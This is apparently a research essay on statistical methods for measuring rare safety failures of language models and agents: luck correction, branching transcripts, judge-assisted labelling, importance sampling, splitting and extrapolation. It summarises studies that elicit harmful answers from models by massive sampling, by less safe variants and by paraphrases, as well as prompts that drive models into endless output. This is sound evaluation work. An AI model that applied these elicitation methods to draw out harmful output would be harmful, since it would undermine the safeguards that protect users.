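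The correction removes 40% of the variance, so the evaluator needs 40% fewer runs. This is useful, but far less than one might expect from the poker results, given a predictor this good.

There is a simple way to see where the limit comes from. Let $q$ be the predicted probability of failure for a run, and assume the predictions are accurate, so that runs with a prediction of 8% fail 8% of the time. Then $\mathbb{E}[q^2] = p\,\mathbb{E}[q \mid \text{failure}]$, and the share of the variance that the correction removes is

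$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q \mid \text{failure}] - p}{1-p}.$$

When failures are rare, this is close to the average probability that the predictor gave to the runs that later failed. That average is 7.2% in the first example and 40.5% in the second. Each signal catches about 90% of failures, but escalations produce more false alarms. More than eleven escalations are harmless for every one that ends in failure, compared with about 1.2 harmless flags for every correct one.

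White and Bowling's method reduced the number of hands needed in two-player limit poker by 85%. To reduce the number of runs needed in a safety test by as much, a predictor would have to give the failing runs an average failure probability of about 85%. A predictor that reads only the scenario and the user's messages can't account for the randomness in the model's own sampling, so it is unlikely to reach 85% unless the model fails almost every time in certain situations.

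### Computing a probability instead of observing an outcome

If one token decides whether the model fails, the evaluator can score the run with that token's probability instead of a 1 or a 0. Miller calculates that this removes two-thirds of the variance when the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions.

Luck correction can help even more when failures are rare. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 100 gives the model a 10% chance of failing, a risky prompt would score 0.1 every time. The variance per prompt falls from 0.000999 to 0.000099, so the evaluator needs about a tenth as many prompts. But if the model always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, the computed probabilities are all 1 or 0 and the variance stays the same.

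Most failures worth testing for span more than one token. The failure rate on a prompt is then the combined probability of all failing responses. Reichherzer and colleagues note that this sum has too many terms to evaluate. In their main example, a model must complete a line of code that compares two secret tokens, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand runs typically produce no failure. Even then, an evaluator could get a lower bound on the failure rate by adding up the probabilities of a few obvious failing completions. For longer programs, this bound could be far too low because failures take several forms.

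Luck is even harder to correct for in models that reason before acting. The evaluator can sample the reasoning and then compute the probability of the final decision, but the reasoning has usually determined that decision already, so this correction probably removes little luck.

### Branching from a partial transcript

Another option is to stop a run partway, save its state, and continue it many times. With $n$ partial transcripts and $K$ continuations of each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

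$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{K}\right),$$

where $q$ is now the true probability of failure from the saved point. This is Miller's formula for repeated answers, with partial transcripts in place of questions. Branching shrinks the second term, which is 94% of the total in the escalation example and is exactly what correcting for the user leaves behind.

How much compute branching saves depends on how late in the run the branching point comes. Suppose nine-tenths of a run's compute comes before the user decides whether to escalate, and the evaluator branches right after that decision. Twelve continuations take 2.1 times the compute of a single run and reduce the variance by a factor of 7.1, so they need about 30% of the compute that single runs would need for the same precision. If the decision comes halfway through, about four continuations is best, and branching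 saves only about a quarter of the compute. Both figures assume that every conversation with an escalation carries the same 8% risk. If the model's behavior is already settled by the branching point, all the continuations end the same way and the extra ones waste compute.

Branching also makes luck correction more useful. With twelve continuations, the variance per partial transcript is 0.00125, of which 0.00056 comes from the user's decision. Correcting for that decision therefore removes 45% of the variance, compared with 6% without branching. An evaluator who tried the correction before branching and gave up on it would have missed this improvement.

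The test environment must be able to return to an earlier state, including files, tool states and the conversation. When calculating the standard error, the evaluator has to treat each partial transcript as one independent unit, however many continuations it has. The calculations here use the same number of continuations for every partial transcript. Running more continuations from transcripts that look dangerous is called splitting, a method for rare events.

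### Graded severity scores

Graded scores reduce noise by counting near misses. Suppose a model fails on 1% of runs and nearly fails on another 10%, and the judge scores a failure as 1 and a near miss as 0.3. If a new version halves both rates, detecting the change with 80% power takes about 520 runs per model using graded scores and 4,670 using a yes-or-no score.

If the new version halves failures but has as many near misses as before, graded scores need about 9,500 runs, twice as many as yes-or-no scores need, because the near misses add only noise. An evaluator should therefore check, on models that fail often enough to measure, whether near misses and failures rise and fall together. I would hesitate to assume they do, since training a model to stop at the last moment would reduce failures and increase near misses.

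### Cheap judges and a few human labels

Researchers have tested several relatives of luck correction on language models, but these mostly save human labels, not runs. They help when running the model is cheap and reading transcripts is expensive. The best known is prediction-powered inference. A cheap judge scores a large number $N$ of transcripts, people label a small number $n$, and the labeled ones show how far off the judge is:

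$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

Here $f$ is the judge's verdict and $Y$ is the human label. The verdict serves as a control variate, and its average comes from the large unlabeled set. A tuned version multiplies the verdicts by a coefficient, as in the general formula for control variates. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb that the tuned version saves a share of labels roughly equal to the squared correlation between verdicts and labels.

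Tuning the coefficient matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose the judge is the predictor described above, which flags 2% of transcripts and catches 90% of failures. It agrees with people on 98.8% of transcripts, but the untuned formula gives an estimate with 20% more variance than human labels alone, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. With the best coefficient, about 0.45, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by 40%.

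Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than the tuned version when labels and verdicts are both yes-or-no and people label a random sample. They also prove that if the judge errs at least as often as the model fails, the saving is at most half the labels. This limit applies to the example, where the judge errs on 1.2% of transcripts and the model fails on 1%. High agreement with people doesn't guarantee any saving, since a judge that never flags anything would agree with them on 99% of these transcripts but save no labels.

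The limit is less strict for a more accurate judge. A judge that makes one-fifth as many errors as the model has failures could reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of ten. At a failure rate of 0.1%, such a judge would make one error in 5,000 transcripts. Even the most consistent judge that Weng and colleagues tested contradicted itself far more often than that, though the test set included many ambiguous transcripts.

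Measured savings in human labels are modest even for common outcomes. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimated how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. Off-the-shelf judges saved up to 12.2% of the human labels, and a judge fine-tuned on earlier human preferences saved 24.8%. The squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the human labels predicted the savings almost perfectly, so an evaluator can use a small pilot to check whether a judge is worth using. Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped, but not enough to exceed the limit on savings for models as good as the judge.

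Accepting some bias can reduce the error a little further. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate together with the judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate, and restricts the judge's two rates to ranges that fit the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when transcripts were also grouped by the judge's confidence. When failures are rare, the range for the detection rate is based on few examples. If people label 1,000 transcripts and find ten failures, of which the judge caught nine, the method's 75% range for the detection rate is 71% to 94%.

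A small labeled sample can also miss a whole kind of failure. If the judge overlooks something that the model does in 0.1% of runs, 500 human labels will contain no example of it 61% of the time. In those cases, the estimate is too low and its standard error doesn't reflect the missed failure, even though the method is unbiased on average.

### Reusing labels from an older model

Developers often have human labels for an older model and want to evaluate a new one. Off-policy evaluation tries to do this by weighting each labeled response by how much more likely the new model is to produce it. A doubly robust estimator combines these weights with a judge:

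$$\hat{p}_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}\,(Y_i - f_i).$$

The first sum is over the new model's responses, and the second is over the old model's. $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the new and old models give to response $y_i$ on prompt $x_i$. The method has its name because the estimate is right if either the weights or the judge's predictions are right.

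The weights are unreliable for long responses because each one is a product of ratios over all the tokens. If the average log ratio is −0.01 per token, a typical 500-token response gets a weight of about 0.007. The weights still average 1, so a handful of responses must have enormous ones. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves that the correction is then usually close to zero, which leaves the judge's bias in place, and occasionally extremely large.

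*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compares 13 estimators on about 5,000 chatbot prompts. Running each model and scoring the new responses with a calibrated judge ranked pairs of models correctly 94.4% of the time, slightly more often than the doubly robust method (94.1%), which Landesberg and Narayan had expected to win. Weights without a judge did no better than chance. The simpler method reached 99% accuracy at one-fourteenth of the usual price when 5% of responses had expensive labels, though these labels came from GPT-5, not from people. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful model, whose answers the calibrated judge overrated, but a check against a few expensive labels detected the problem.

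Xiang and colleagues replace the weights with ones based on how similar the responses are in meaning. In their main experiments, this method had the smallest errors of those they compared, but the errors still averaged between 1 and 10 percentage points. That may be good enough for a win rate near 50%, but it is too large an error for a failure rate of 1%. The method also doesn't yet cover conversations with several turns. Safety evaluators can nearly always run the new model, so they have little reason to rely on old responses.

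### A developer grading its own model

Kim and Sandholm showed that an analyst who picks the value function after seeing the data can make any player appear to win. A developer testing its own model could do the same and has a stronger motive, and it could bias the result without choosing absurd values.

Suppose a test has ten independent chance events, each of which affects the failure count as much as the user's escalation does, and the developer has an accurate value function for all of them. Correcting for all ten gives an unbiased estimate. If the developer reports only the corrections that turn out to lower the failure rate, the estimate drops by about 3 failures per 1,000 runs on average, a third of the true 8.9, even though each correction would pass an audit. Trying several judges and keeping the most favorable one has a similar effect.

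The developer should therefore fix the value function, and the list of events it will correct for, before the first run. Depositing both with an outside party would let others check that they were fixed in advance. The theory behind cheap judges has the same requirement. Chen and colleagues assume that the predictor is independent of the test data, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) recommends training it on a separate, external set of labels. If no earlier data exist, the developer can split the test data, as Kim and Sandholm did with the Pluribus hands.

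A predictor from an earlier version of the model is fine for luck correction, though it may remove less noise if the new version fails in different ways.

Developers should also publish the uncorrected count, so that readers can see how much the correction changed it. In the escalation example, an honestly applied correction changes the count by more than 1.5 failures per 1,000 runs only about one time in twenty, so a much larger change would need an explanation.

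## Importance sampling and splitting

In a test for a rare failure, most trials cover situations where the model is unlikely to fail. Importance sampling moves trials to situations where failures are common, then gives each failure less weight so that the estimate still describes the original distribution. Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. Unlike luck correction, both methods produce more failures per trial.

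### Oversampling failures and reweighting them

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of run $x$ in the distribution of interest, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator draws $n$ runs from a different distribution $Q$ and gives each one a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,F(x_i).$$

Each term averages $\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,F(x) = \sum_x P(x)F(x) = p$, so the estimate is unbiased as long as $Q$ can produce every run that might fail. The average square of a term is $\sum_x P(x)\,w(x)\,F(x)$, which gives the variance

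$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(p\;\mathbb{E}_P[w \mid \text{failure}] - p^2\Big).$$

The average in this formula is over failures as they occur under $P$. Plain sampling gives every run a weight of 1. When failures are rare, the $p^2$ hardly matters, so a test with importance sampling needs about $\mathbb{E}_P[w \mid \text{failure}]$ times as many runs as a test with plain sampling.

In the example from the previous section, the user escalates in 10% of runs, and the model fails on 8% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Suppose the evaluator makes the user escalate in half the runs. Each failure after an escalation then counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 failures, and any other failure counts as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. At the original 10% escalation rate, about 90% of failures follow an escalation, so their average weight is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36. The variance therefore falls by a factor of 2.8,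 compared with the 6% reduction from luck correction.

| Runs with an escalation | Weight after an escalation | Weight otherwise | Variance per run | Runs needed, relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (plain sampling) | 1 | 1 | 0.0088 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.0031 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 | 0.0089 | 1.01 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 90 | 0.082 | 9.3 |

Escalating in 90% of runs gives no gain, even though 90% of the failures occur in runs with an escalation. The few failures without an escalation now count nine times each, which adds as much noise as the extra failures remove.

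In theory, the ideal distribution is

$$Q^*(x) = \frac{P(x)\,F(x)}{p},$$

which produces only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight then equals $p$, so a single run gives the exact answer. Nobody can sample from $Q^*$ without already knowing $p$ and which runs fail, but it shows what to aim for.

$Q^*$ can also mislead. Under it the user escalates in 90% of runs, which is too many here because the evaluator controls only the user, and the model's tokens remain random. If situation $x$ leads to failure with probability $p_x$, it is best to sample $x$ in proportion to $P(x)\sqrt{p_x}$. In the example, that is 0.1 × √0.08 = 0.0283 for escalations and 0.9 × √0.001 = 0.0285 for the rest, so each gets almost exactly half of the runs.

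### When a few weights dominate

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. In practice, the evaluator may not notice when the method goes wrong.

If the user escalates in 900 of 1,000 runs, about 72 of those 900 fail, and at a weight of 0.11 each they contribute 0.80 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. In 90% of such tests, the other 100 runs contain no failures. The evaluator then reports a failure rate of about 0.80% with a standard error of 0.09 points. The true rate is 0.89% and the true standard error is 0.30 points, so the estimate is slightly too low and looks about three times as precise as it is. In most of the remaining tests, one failure without an escalation raises the estimate to about 1.7%.

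The error can be much larger. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) uses an example in which each sample is 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity to estimate is the average weight, which is 1. With 100 samples, there is a better than even chance that none has more than 62 heads. In those cases the estimate averages about 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.03. Samples with more heads would have corrected the estimate, but none occurred, so the standard error can't reflect them either.

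Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove exactly when the method works. The estimate converges to the true rate, in relative terms, if and only if

$$\frac{w(x)}{np} \to 0$$

for a failure $x$ drawn from the original distribution. The denominator $np$ is the number of failures that a plain test of the same size would expect, so nearly every natural failure must have a weight far below that number. In the example $np$ is 8.9. With escalations in half the runs, no weight exceeds 1.8. With escalations in 90%, a tenth of natural failures have a weight of 9.

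An evaluator can't check this condition directly without knowing what the natural failures look like. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest dividing the largest weight by the total weight and trusting the estimate only if the result is small, say below 1%. This catches many problems, but they give a counterexample, and the escalation test is another. It passes the check because its largest weight is 9 out of a total of about 1,000.

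Limiting the weights in advance seems safer. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the runs comes from the original distribution and the evaluator computes the weights for the mixture, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$, and the variance can't exceed $1/\lambda$ times that of plain sampling. An equal mix of the 90% design and the original 10% gives escalations in 50% of runs, which happens to be the best design.

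Importance sampling also can't improve the guarantee from a clean result. After $n$ runs without a failure, the rule of three limits the failure rate under $Q$ to $3/n$. But the undiscovered failures might all be in the runs with the largest weight, so the bound on the original failure rate is $3\,w_{\max}/n$. Weights average 1, so $w_{\max}$ is at least 1 and the bound is never tighter than the $3/n$ from ordinary sampling. If half of 1,000 runs contain escalations, the bound is 0.54% instead of 0.3%. An evaluator can claim a tighter bound only by assuming that the situations tested less often are also safer.

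### The first tests on language models

Computing a weight requires $P(x)$, the probability that a user types prompt $x$, which evaluators rarely know. Researchers have avoided this problem either by inventing a distribution of prompts or by fixing the prompt and studying only the randomness in the model's answers.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, took the first approach. They used three small models, with one to four layers, and eight artificial prompt distributions, such as strings of random Spanish tokens. The models always chose their most likely next token, so all the luck came from the prompt. Wu and Hilton compared methods for estimating how often a given token would come next, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts.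 The methods could use only 65,536, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. The first raised the probability of each prompt token according to how much more likely it made the target output, treating each position in the prompt separately. The second took a random walk through whole prompts, so it could also find tokens that mattered in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, presumably because larger models respond more to combinations.

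Both importance sampling methods beat the two alternatives, which fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated to its tail. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator who doesn't know the true failure rates can't fit such a curve, and the unadjusted estimates would be less accurate than these results suggest.

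Importance sampling also works only if it finds at least one failure, which Wu and Hilton see as its main weakness. In their example, a model computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to work out by treating the hash as random. Any red-teaming method that finds failures can serve as importance sampling if the evaluator can compute how likely its prompts are under both distributions.

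### Concentrated failures and the cross-entropy method

Importance sampling saves the most trials when failures come from a small, identifiable part of the distribution. In an earlier example, one prompt in 100 gave the model a 10% chance of failing and the rest were harmless. An evaluator who knew which prompts were risky could test only those, weight each result by 0.01, and need 111 times fewer trials.

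Kim and colleagues looked for this kind of concentration in school mathematics questions. They tested three fairly small models on nine question templates, each with about 100,000 versions that varied the names and numbers. They counted a model as failing a question if most of its sampled answers were wrong. The errors often had oddly specific triggers. The 82% of errors mentioned earlier came from gpt-oss-20b, on questions where 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 35 × 43 wrong. A Qwen model sometimes converted cups to teaspoons unnecessarily when the question gave a ratio of "1" cup.

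To find such patterns automatically, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which learns a sampling distribution in rounds:

1. Draw questions from the current distribution, starting with the original one, and run the model on them.
2. Keep the failures and weight them by $P/Q$.
3. For each variable, calculate each value's share of the weighted failures, and shift the sampling probabilities toward those shares.
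4. Repeat (here for ten rounds), then mix in some of the original distribution to limit the weights.

The cross-entropy method is so named because it aims to choose, from a manageable family of distributions, the one closest to $Q^*$ by a measure related to cross-entropy.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the template with the 35 × 43 error. At least 98% of its failures there came from less than 2% of the questions, those with certain values of one variable. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with enough failures to measure, with the largest number of answers per vote and a 10% share of the original distribution, the median saving was 4.6-fold and the second largest was 17-fold. These figures include the questions used to learn the distribution.

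The saving is limited even when failures are strongly concentrated. If 82% of failures involve one value and the evaluator changes only how often that value appears, the saving can't exceed 1/0.18, or about 5.6-fold, because the other 18% are as hard to find as before. The measured savings on the golf-ball template were 4.5-fold to 5.4-fold.

Kim and colleagues describe sampling in proportion to each question's failure probability as the choice with the lowest variance. That is true only if a question always gives the same result. Otherwise the square-root rule applies, and the difference can be large. Suppose an evaluator samples each group of situations in proportion to its share of the failures. If a group makes up a share $P_g$ of the original distribution and fails with probability $p_g$, its weight is $p/p_g$, and the average weight of a natural failure is

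$$\sum_g \frac{P_g\,p_g}{p}\cdot\frac{p}{p_g} = \sum_{g:\,p_g>0} P_g,$$

which is the share of ordinary situations that can fail at all. If every situation has some chance of failing, there is no saving. The escalation example shows this exactly. The cross-entropy method would learn to escalate in 90% of runs, the design that gained nothing.

This probably explains why voting mattered so much. A majority vote makes the result on each question more consistent, so more questions have a failure probability near 0 or 1. For the Qwen model on one template, the saving rose from 3.7-fold with four answers per vote to 16.4-fold with sixteen. For Gemini on its best template, it rose from 2.8-fold with eight answers to 156-fold with sixteen. Safety evaluators usually care about single answers, because users don't take a majority vote over many answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method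 may work less well without voting. With the fewest answers per vote they tried, the median saving was only about twofold.

These results all come from arithmetic tasks. We don't yet know whether harmful behavior is as concentrated, or whether it concentrates on features that an evaluator can list in a template.

### Harmful answers to a fixed request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took the second approach. They held the prompt fixed and measured how much the outcome depends on which answer the model happens to sample. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, each model produced one greedy answer, always choosing the most likely token, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

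| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The safety ranking also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

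With this many samples, even a very good judge could create false failures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The result for Olmo suggests that false alarms aren't the main explanation. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo had a flagged answer, so if false alarms were spread evenly over its answers, there was at most about one in 50,000. That rate couldn't explain the flagged answers for 74% of requests to Llama, unless Llama's harmless answers are much easier to mistake for harmful ones.

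To avoid drawing 10,000 samples, Angell and colleagues sampled answers from a less safe variant of each model. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

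The variant must not be too unsafe. Angell and colleagues found that a more harmful variant failed more often but matched the original model less closely, which made the estimates noisier. This is the same problem as escalating in 90% of runs. They chose a suitable variant for each model by applying the cross-entropy method to a tenth of the requests.

The comparison with brute force is convincing for moderately rare failures but weak for the rarest. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 samples contain about ten failures, which gives a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. At 0.01%, they contain one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which brute force found no failure, so the comparison doesn't test the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 × 10⁻¹². An estimate that small could be right, but it could also occur because the variant's harmful answers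 were ones the original model would hardly ever give, while the original's typical failures never appeared in the sample.

A precise estimate for one exact wording may also be of little use. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. That paraphrase alone brings the average over all 25 to at least 1.1%. This sensitivity to wording is another reason to test new prompts rather than repeat the same ones.

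Long transcripts are harder still, because small differences per token multiply, as they do when evaluators reuse an older model's labels. A variant might make failures 100 times as common but give each token of the original model's failing transcripts 1% less probability because its style differs slightly. The typical weight of a natural failure would then start at 0.01 and grow by 1% per token, reaching 1 after about 460 tokens and cancelling the advantage. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. The method also needs the model's weights and token probabilities, so outside evaluators usually can't use it on commercial models.

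### Splitting a rare failure into steps

The cross-entropy method as Kim and colleagues use it has to see some failures before it can learn anything. In splitting, near misses are enough. Let $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ be increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, with the failure itself last. Then

$$p = \Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots\Pr(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

A probability of one in 10,000 becomes a product of four probabilities of one in ten, and each of these is easy to estimate.

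Wu and Hilton note that researchers had used splitting on image classifiers by 2019. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply a version called subset simulation to language models. Their system, RareTrap, looks for answers that run to at least 20,000 tokens and for answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. It works as follows:

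1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a chosen distribution and measure the length of each answer.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets the first threshold.
3. From each of the 100, make a chain of nine new prompts through small random changes, rejecting any change that takes the answer below the threshold. The acceptance rule is designed so that the new prompts follow the original distribution, restricted to prompts above the threshold.
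4. Repeat with a higher threshold until at least a tenth of the prompts reach 20,000 tokens.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About 335 of the last 1,000 prompts produced answers of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%. This took 3,700 queries. The same number of plain samples would contain 1.2 such answers on average, and would contain none 29% of the time.

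If all the prompts were independent, the estimate from 3,700 queries would have a relative standard error of about 17%. The prompts in a chain resemble each other, so the error is larger. It would be about 46% if each chain of ten carried only as much information as one prompt. Splitting still helps, because plain sampling would have a relative standard error of about 90%.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones, using between 200 and 3,700 queries for each main result. The method needs only the model's answers, so it can be used through a commercial interface. In four cases they compared it with plain sampling, and the average of five runs fell within the plain estimate's 95% interval each time. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer events. The method can also get stuck. In one check with different settings, two runs on Qwen3-14B sometimes failed to raise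 the threshold between rounds, and each ended without an estimate after 5,500 queries.

Eshra and colleagues stress that the probabilities are not deployment rates. RareTrap builds each prompt by drawing random numbers and converting them to 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a second model called the surrogate. Few real users would type prompts like these, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones. One reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning, reached 20,000 tokens on every prompt tested, and it would be useless if it did that with ordinary users. The probabilities also depend on the surrogate. One Nemotron model exceeded the limit on 54.5% of prompts with one surrogate and 0.93% with another.

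Splitting works for answer length because length varies by degree, and prompts with fairly long answers are often close to prompts with endless ones. Some safety failures may lack such intermediate steps. If a model either refuses or complies, a prompt that draws a slightly less firm refusal may be no closer to one that draws compliance. An evaluator would need a severity score that rises before the failure, which isn't guaranteed, as the earlier example of near misses that don't rise and fall with failures shows.

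For agents, an evaluator can also split within a run by continuing dangerous-looking partial transcripts more often than safe-looking ones. In the earlier branching example, running twelve continuations of every transcript cut the compute to about 30% of what single runs need. Running thirty continuations after an escalation and four otherwise, then averaging the results within each transcript, would cut it to 18%. This version doesn't require changing the user's behavior or computing token probabilities.

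### Comparing two models

A sampling distribution that suits one model can be bad for another. Suppose a developer fixes the model in the escalation example so that it fails on only 1% of runs with an escalation, but the fix also raises its failure rate on the other runs to 0.5%. Its overall failure rate falls from 0.89% to 0.55%. The best design for the old version has the user escalate in half the runs. That design needs 51% more runs than plain sampling when used on the new version, for which the best share of escalations is 14%.

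A badly matched design can also distort the comparison. If 900 of 1,000 runs contain escalations, there is a 61% chance that the new version never fails in the other 100. When that happens, its estimated failure rate is about 0.1%, against about 0.8% for the old version, so the fix appears to cut the failure rate eightfold when the true reduction is 1.6-fold. The reported standard errors would support the wrong conclusion. This risk is realistic because developers tend to look for failures where the old model had them, and a fix is most likely to remove those failures.

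The evaluator can use a different sampling distribution for each model, as long as both estimates refer to the same original distribution. The variance of the difference is then the sum of the two variances, with no reduction from pairing. Alternatively, the evaluator can test both models on the same situations, drawing half from the distribution that suits the first model and half from the one that suits the second. With weights computed for the mixture, no weight is more than twice what it would be under a model's own distribution, so each estimate needs at most about twice as many runs, and pairing may offset some of that increase. The mixture also protects against missing failures that only one model has, if someone has found a suitable distribution for each model.

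## Extrapolation from common failures to rare ones

Extrapolation also starts from situations where failures are common. The evaluator measures failure rates there, fits a curve, and extends it to situations where failures are too rare to observe. As trials accumulate, an importance-sampling estimate approaches the true rate provided the sampling distribution can produce every kind of failure, while an extrapolated estimate does so only if the curve has the right shape.

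Suppose a developer makes a model safer in ten equal steps. The failure rate is 10% after four steps, 3.2% after five and 1% after six, so each step divides it by about 3.2. If this continues, the rate after the tenth step is 0.01%. But if the last four steps divide it by 4, 5, 6.3 and 8, the true rate is 0.001%. More trials at steps four to six would make the estimate of 0.01% look more precise, but it would still be ten times too high.

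Reichherzer and colleagues give a bound that separates these errors. Let $P$ be the true rate, $\hat P$ the extrapolated one, and $\Delta$ the distance from the measured point to the target. Then

$$\left|\ln\frac{\hat P}{P}\right| \;\le\; \text{error in the log of the measured rate} \;+\; \Delta \times \text{error in the slope} \;+\; \frac{C\Delta^2}{2},$$

where $C$ is the fastest that the slope changes anywhere between the two points. More trials shrink the first two terms but not the third. The third term also grows with the square of the distance, and measurements at the starting point can't show how large $C$ is farther along.

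### Forecasting the riskiest of many prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. For each prompt $x$, they estimate $p_x$, the probability that the model fails on it, which can be above zero even if every sampled answer was safe. They then study how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts.

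Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that its negative logarithm often follows a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}.$$

Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore divides the exponent by the same factor. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast halves it again at each step:

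| One prompt in | Has a failure probability of at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² (1%) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ (10%) | Forecast |

The evaluator never saw a prompt with more than a 0.01% chance of failure, but forecasts that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will have about a 10% chance. By the same curve, about one prompt in 5.4 million would make the model fail more than half the time.

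The forecast also raises the estimated failure rate. The average of $p_x$ over the 1,000 tested prompts would be about one in 10 million. If the curve held for even the rarest prompts, the average over all prompts would be about 6 in a million, some 50 times higher, because most failures would come from prompts too unusual to appear in the test. A deployment with 100,000 prompts and one answer to each would then have a 43% chance of at least one failure.

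Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p_x)$, which makes the curve a straight line when plotted against $\ln n$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores. With so few points, the forecast depends heavily on luck. If the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts had a failure probability of 0.1% instead of 0.01%, and the other nine were unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 10% to 32%. Even if the curve is exactly right, about a third of 1,000-prompt tests would include a prompt that risky.

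The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type and argue that the chance of exceeding a high score then falls exponentially. The theory alone doesn't justify a straight line at the sample sizes an evaluator can realistically collect. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, point out that the maxima of bell-curve data also tend toward a Gumbel distribution, although the logarithm of a bell curve's tail keeps bending downward. Extending a line fitted to the top of such a sample therefore overestimates the maximum.

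Even when the line is right, the method's forecasts are also too high on average, which is better for a safety test than forecasting too low. By Schwarzer and Niekum's figures for a fit to ten scores, a forecast from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 is, on average, as high as the score expected for the riskiest of about 460,000 prompts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

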